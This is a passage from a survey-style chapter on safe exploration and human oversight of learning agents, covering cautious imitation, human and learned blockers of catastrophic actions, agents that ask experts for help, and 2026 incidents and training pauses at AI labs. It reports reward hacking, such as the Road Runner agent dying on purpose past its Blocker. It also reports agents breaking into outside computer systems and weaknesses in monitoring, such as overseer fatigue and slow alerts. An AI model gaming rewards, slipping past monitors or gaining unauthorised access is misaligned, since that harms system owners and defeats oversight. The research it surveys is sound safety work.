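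When no action fits the budget, the agent has to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models trained side by side could approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible. Even an exact version would not be fully safe, because the agent can still use its budget to do something that people rarely do. If a driver has a fatal accident on one trip in 10,000, an agent imitating that driver can make a fatal accident certain on one particular trip by using 9.2 nats of its budget.

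### Safety and the ceiling

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators of humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A program that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation. They also reject several arguments that a goal-directed part of the imitator might take over. They say such a part would have learned only how its choices affect a computation, and would have no reason to think those choices affect the outside world.

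The historical part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because no human has had the opportunity to take total control, so there are no examples of what people would do with that opportunity. The argument also depends on the imitation being accurate in the kind of new situation where the other results in this section show that imitators are uncertain. It is more convincing for an imitator that does ordinary human work than for one with powers no human has had.

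The price of this safety is performance. Cohen and Hutter justify their pessimistic agent of 2020 mainly by the prospect that it will outperform some mentors, as Mentee can, while an imitator aims only to match them. Mixing in reward can raise an imitator above its expert, but how far depends on what the expert already does. With a penalty of λ per nat instead of a fixed budget, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the best policy as

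agent's probability ∝ imitator's probability · e^(reward/λ).

For example, if λ is 0.1 and the imitator takes a certain action once in 1,000 times, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others raises its probability to 96%. If the imitator never takes the action, its probability stays at zero whatever the reward. The agent can therefore do better than the expert's average if the expert sometimes acts better than usual and the reward is higher on those occasions. The agent may also combine good actions that the expert has never combined.

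The budget limits how long this can last. The coin-tossing mentor described earlier averages 0.75 because heads gives a reward of 1 and tails 0.5. Always choosing heads uses 0.69 nats per toss, so 10 nats last for 14 tosses. Spread over 1,000 tosses, they raise the average to about 0.785, and over a million tosses to only 0.751. With an ordinary Bayesian imitator, lasting improvement could use much less of the budget. If, after some new event, the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the mentor always choosing heads from then on, the agent can do so forever using 6.9 nats. The same uncertainty lets the agent make dangerous departures using little of the budget, and the cautious imitator removes much of both the improvement and the danger. Cohen and colleagues expect their remedy to allow performance somewhat above human level, but concede that it offers "no roadmap to A+ performance".

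In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one reader doubted that imitation is a more limited guide than reward, because an agent that can tell what would earn reward in a new situation can probably also tell what normal behaviour would be. Another replied that reward can guide an agent further, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps towards it. That is a good reason to add reward where people can check the result and a bad attempt does no lasting harm. The silent teacher is an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An empty reply scored only 0.5, but empty messages left room for more replies, and each reply added to the total reward.

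## Asking human experts in practice

Most of the guarantees so far assume a mentor who is always available, answers at once and never causes a catastrophe. The mentor in Mentee's gridworld experiment met these conditions because it was a program. Experiments with trained agents give a better idea of how much of an expert's time such methods use and whether the agents ask at the right moments.

### Blocking actions before they happen

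A person can also watch the agent and block dangerous actions instead of acting for it, an option that Cohen and colleagues considered for Mentee. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that works with any learning algorithm. A program between the agent and the environment lets the person check each action before it takes effect. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a grid with pits of lava. If it tries to step into a pit, the program blocks the action, reports that the agent is still in the same cell, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no sign that anyone intervened, but the low reward makes it less likely to try the step again.

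The program also remembers the blocked action and blocks it automatically from then on. On a small grid, the person can stop watching once the agent has tried every fatal step once. In a larger environment the agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so the person's decisions become training data for a classifier, which learns to tell catastrophic actions from harmless ones. If the classifier does well on examples it has not seen, it takes over from the person.

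The person doesn't need perfect knowledge. Suppose their estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most b, and they block every action that seems more than 2b worse than the best one. They will never block the best action, and every action they allow is at most 4b worse than the best. At the one-way door in world B, leaving is worth 0.5 less than staying, so a person with b = 0.1 is certain to block the door, but one with b = 0.15 might let the robot through. Abel and colleagues state that the agent's value always stays within 4b of the best possible, but their proof covers only a single inferior action followed by optimal ones. A series of permitted actions can lose much more than 4b.

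They tested blocking in a simplified version of the video game Pong, where exceeding a speed limit with the paddle counted as a catastrophe. After 400,000 actions, an agent trained without blocking did almost as well as one trained with it, but its total reward over the whole period was about five times worse. A program checked the paddle's speed instead of a person, who would have had a huge amount of work and might have slowed the training too much.

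### Watching Atari games for four and a half hours

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), two of the researchers oversaw agents learning to play three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, the game ran slowly while the overseer checked every frame and blocked catastrophic actions. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it replaced the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. They set it to err towards blocking safe actions rather than allowing catastrophic ones.

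| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | What followed a block | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | The agent had to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

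Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the rate in Road Runner was 50 times lower, but that still amounts to 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain from dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level and earned more points there than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept the death rate very low at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked different from the others.

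The researchers then checked the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and found mistakes in the human labels. Correcting them took 20 minutes, and after retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Most of the remaining deaths had apparently come from a few labeling mistakes that the Blocker had learned to repeat.

Saunders and colleagues also tried punishing catastrophes without blocking them. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, they seem to have kept forgetting to avoid the bottom of the screen. An agent that stays away from it no longer receives the penalty, while its network keeps changing for other reasons. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting the move only when the researchers switched off learning and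 had it always take its preferred action. Such an agent therefore needs a blocker for as long as it keeps learning. In Pong, at least, the same Blocker also worked for other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

### Why careful agents need more watching

Saunders and colleagues calculate the overseer's time as

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

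In Pong, these numbers were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 4.4 hours. The second number was low because the untrained agent kept trying the forbidden move. After 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the move and tried it only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with the trained agent, collecting the same 120 examples to teach the Blocker this very simple rule would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is 111 days without a break or 333 eight-hour working days.

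A danger that the agent takes a long time to reach requires just as much human labor. In the exploration game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can die by walking off a ledge. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching those frames would take a person at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years.

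The overseer's interventions can also make oversight take longer. In Space Invaders, once the overseer had blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the other two. Collecting examples involving those two would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers solved this by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right, but choosing where the agent starts may be impossible with a real robot.

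Saunders and colleagues suggest having agents look for catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them, because this provides examples quickly. The robot at the lift shaft would be encouraged to push the barrier, and the overseer would be relied on to stop it every time. Another suggestion is to call the person only when the agent is near danger or somewhere unfamiliar, much as in the theory of asking about unfamiliar inputs. The rule for when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

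### Recognising a bad action and knowing a safe one

The overseers did not have to be good at the games, because Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the paddle can always turn back just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point is harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time an ordinary observer sees that the ball is out of reach, no move can save the point. Abel and colleagues make the same argument about cars. Someone watching a slow car can brake just before it hits something, but with a fast car they have to see the danger much sooner.

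An overseer that blocks a dangerous action also needs a way to replace it. The researchers specified the replacement in advance for Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the agent chose again until the Blocker accepted its choice, and the Blocker always allowed the action it considered least dangerous. This rule allows a fatal action if every available action is fatal.

Recognizing danger is sometimes easier than acting safely. A passenger may see that a car is starting to skid without knowing how to steer out of it, but a mentor who takes the wheel needs to know how. In other cases, acting safely is easier than judging whether a proposed action is safe. A surgeon can do a familiar operation well but be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar one, proposed by a machine, would harm the patient. Having people block an agent's actions works best where they can see the danger coming and doing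 nothing is safe.

### An agent that asks after its mistake

An overseer who has to check everything soon runs out of time, so it would help if the agent knew when to ask. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in CoinRun, a game where the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run to the right. In the test levels the coin was somewhere else, and the agent often ran straight past it. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

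The expert in this study was a second agent, trained on the test levels, which chose the next action whenever the first agent asked. Trinh and colleagues compared several reasons for asking, each on 1,000 levels:

- **The agent is unsure what to do.** It asks when, for example, even its most likely action has a low probability. Five measures of this kind did about equally well.
- **The screen looks unusual.** An anomaly detector called Deep SVDD learns what the training images have in common and scores how much a new image differs from them.
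- **The agent's internal features look unusual.** The same detector examines the numbers with which the agent's network represents the screen.
- **Chance.** The agent asks with a fixed probability at every step.

The researchers set a threshold to control how often the agent asked. For the measures of uncertainty, they took thresholds from the training levels. If the agent was less sure than the threshold on 20% of steps in training, it also asked on about 20% of steps in the test, so moving the coin had hardly changed how unsure the agent was overall.

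Every method earned more reward than never asking. But agents that relied on their uncertainty mostly asked at the wall on the far right, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when they passed the coin. Asking at the wall can help only if the agent can still go back.

Looking for anomalies in the agent's internal features worked better than measuring its uncertainty, while looking for them on the screen worked only slightly better. Asking the expert at random clearly beat measuring uncertainty and did about as well as looking for anomalies in the internal features. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because some came early, before the agent had made a mistake.

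They also trained two rules for asking directly on the test levels, with the expert available, to see how much better an agent could do. One rule used the screen and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other used only the first agent's internal features and asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and on 13.4% when it was not, mostly near ledges, where a wrong jump could carry the agent over the coin. Both rules did better than the expert playing alone, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

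The difference between these two rules suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. The agent had never needed to recognise coins, because running right always led to one. Plaut and colleagues' theory requires inputs that differ in dangerous ways to be far apart, but the agent's features may not distinguish a level with a misplaced coin from the levels it has already seen.

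### Nineteen environments without a best rule

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm that follows instructions. Plaut, who worked on the theory, took part in both studies. The experts were again programs. The agent, called the novice, had mastered its training tasks without help and had access to the expert only in the test, on unfamiliar tasks. At each step it had to decide whether it or the expert should act, including when to take back control.

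Each step by the expert carried a penalty of α times the expert's average reward per step. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 points per step, so 20 steps of help subtract 1 point. With α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task ends with about zero points. The researchers combined each method's results for several values of α into a single score.

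Since the expert was not available during training, the researchers used a rehearsal to choose the threshold for asking. A weaker version of the novice stood in for the novice, and the novice stood in for the expert. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. But the researchers had left out environments for which they could not set up a realistic rehearsal, so the result may not hold for those. The rehearsal also requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks.

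No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking the expert at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Measures of the novice's confidence did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas in CoinRun the detector had done better when it used the agent's internal features. So designers can't assume that a signal that worked in one task will work in another.

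In most environments, the methods did no better even when the researchers chose the threshold using the real test, so better tuning would have changed little. In 10 environments, however, rules trained directly on the test tasks with the expert did much better. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a single threshold on a single signal is too simple a rule.

The good results for random questions are little evidence that asking at random prevents rare fatal mistakes. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps will make an irreversible decision without help four times out of five. It can still get a good average score, because most tasks offer many chances for useful help and the agent starts over after a failed attempt.

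### The limits of an expert's attention

The benchmark assigns the same cost to every step of help. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with time and circumstances, and that simulated experts may lack the biases of real people.

Delay is the easiest of these problems to measure. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds for each observation, and their overseer took 0.8 seconds in Pong. A task that moves faster than this has to be slowed down or done without the person. Waiting for someone to check an action is often possible in software, but not for a car in traffic.

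People may also get tired or start to approve everything out of habit. In the Pong experiment, the overseer saw an attempted catastrophe about every two minutes. The more careful agent would attempt one in every 100,000 observations, or about one every 22 hours. Someone who approved every action without looking would then be right 99.999% of the time. None of these four studies tested whether a person stays alert when attempts are this rare. Three used programs as experts or overseers, and human oversight in the fourth lasted only a few hours. The theoretical guarantees account for the number of questions the agent asks but assume that this number doesn't affect the quality of the answers.

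Some actions are also too complex to judge one at a time. In Pong, the overseer only had to look at the position of the paddle. When a language model works on a problem for hours, each step may look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and first made available to its own staff. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, gave users more insight and control, and then restored limited access.

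OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows how a company can divide this work between people and programs. Automatic detectors check everything the most capable models produce in training and tests that involve tools, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough programs. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. Staff must handle the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

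Pausing by default means the staff don't need to know what the model should have done instead. But the two periods add up to an hour. An agent that acts once per second can take 3,600 actions in that time, and pausing doesn't undo them.

### When laboratories paused training

Saunders and colleagues defined deaths in Road Runner as catastrophes, but the game can always be restarted. Much of the research in earlier sections also treats mistakes in training as something a reset can undo. In 2026, several incidents showed that AI systems that can run code and use tools can make mistakes that a reset does not undo. In July, during a test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and restarting the test could not undo the break-in.

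In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Other research continued, and OpenAI later said that some of the affected work had resumed under stronger controls.

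Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic then assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

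Neither company gave exploration as the reason for its pause. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Fortune reports that OpenAI also told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In Anthropic's three incidents, the models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment. In the Institute's test, the model had internet access by design. These facts explain how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they acted as they did, and Anthropic was still analysing the incidents when it published its account. The cases are therefore evidence about resets, but they don't show that agents caused harm by trying actions to see what would happen.

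OpenAI has since made it harder to start or continue a training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for a structured safety document before any reinforcement-learning run on its most advanced models may continue. 卜's Chinese news report on these guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that a colleague must write a dissenting report on each document and that any senior reviewer can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, so a tired or absent overseer delays the work instead of letting it continue unchecked.

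In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) went further and advised training such models without any live internet access. This resembles how parents, in Cohen and colleagues' comparison, keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic. If the isolation holds, nothing a model tries during training can affect outside systems. Because the Hugging Face incident showed that capable models may get past such a barrier, OpenAI also monitors the models and has its strongest ones try to break out so that it can find weaknesses first.
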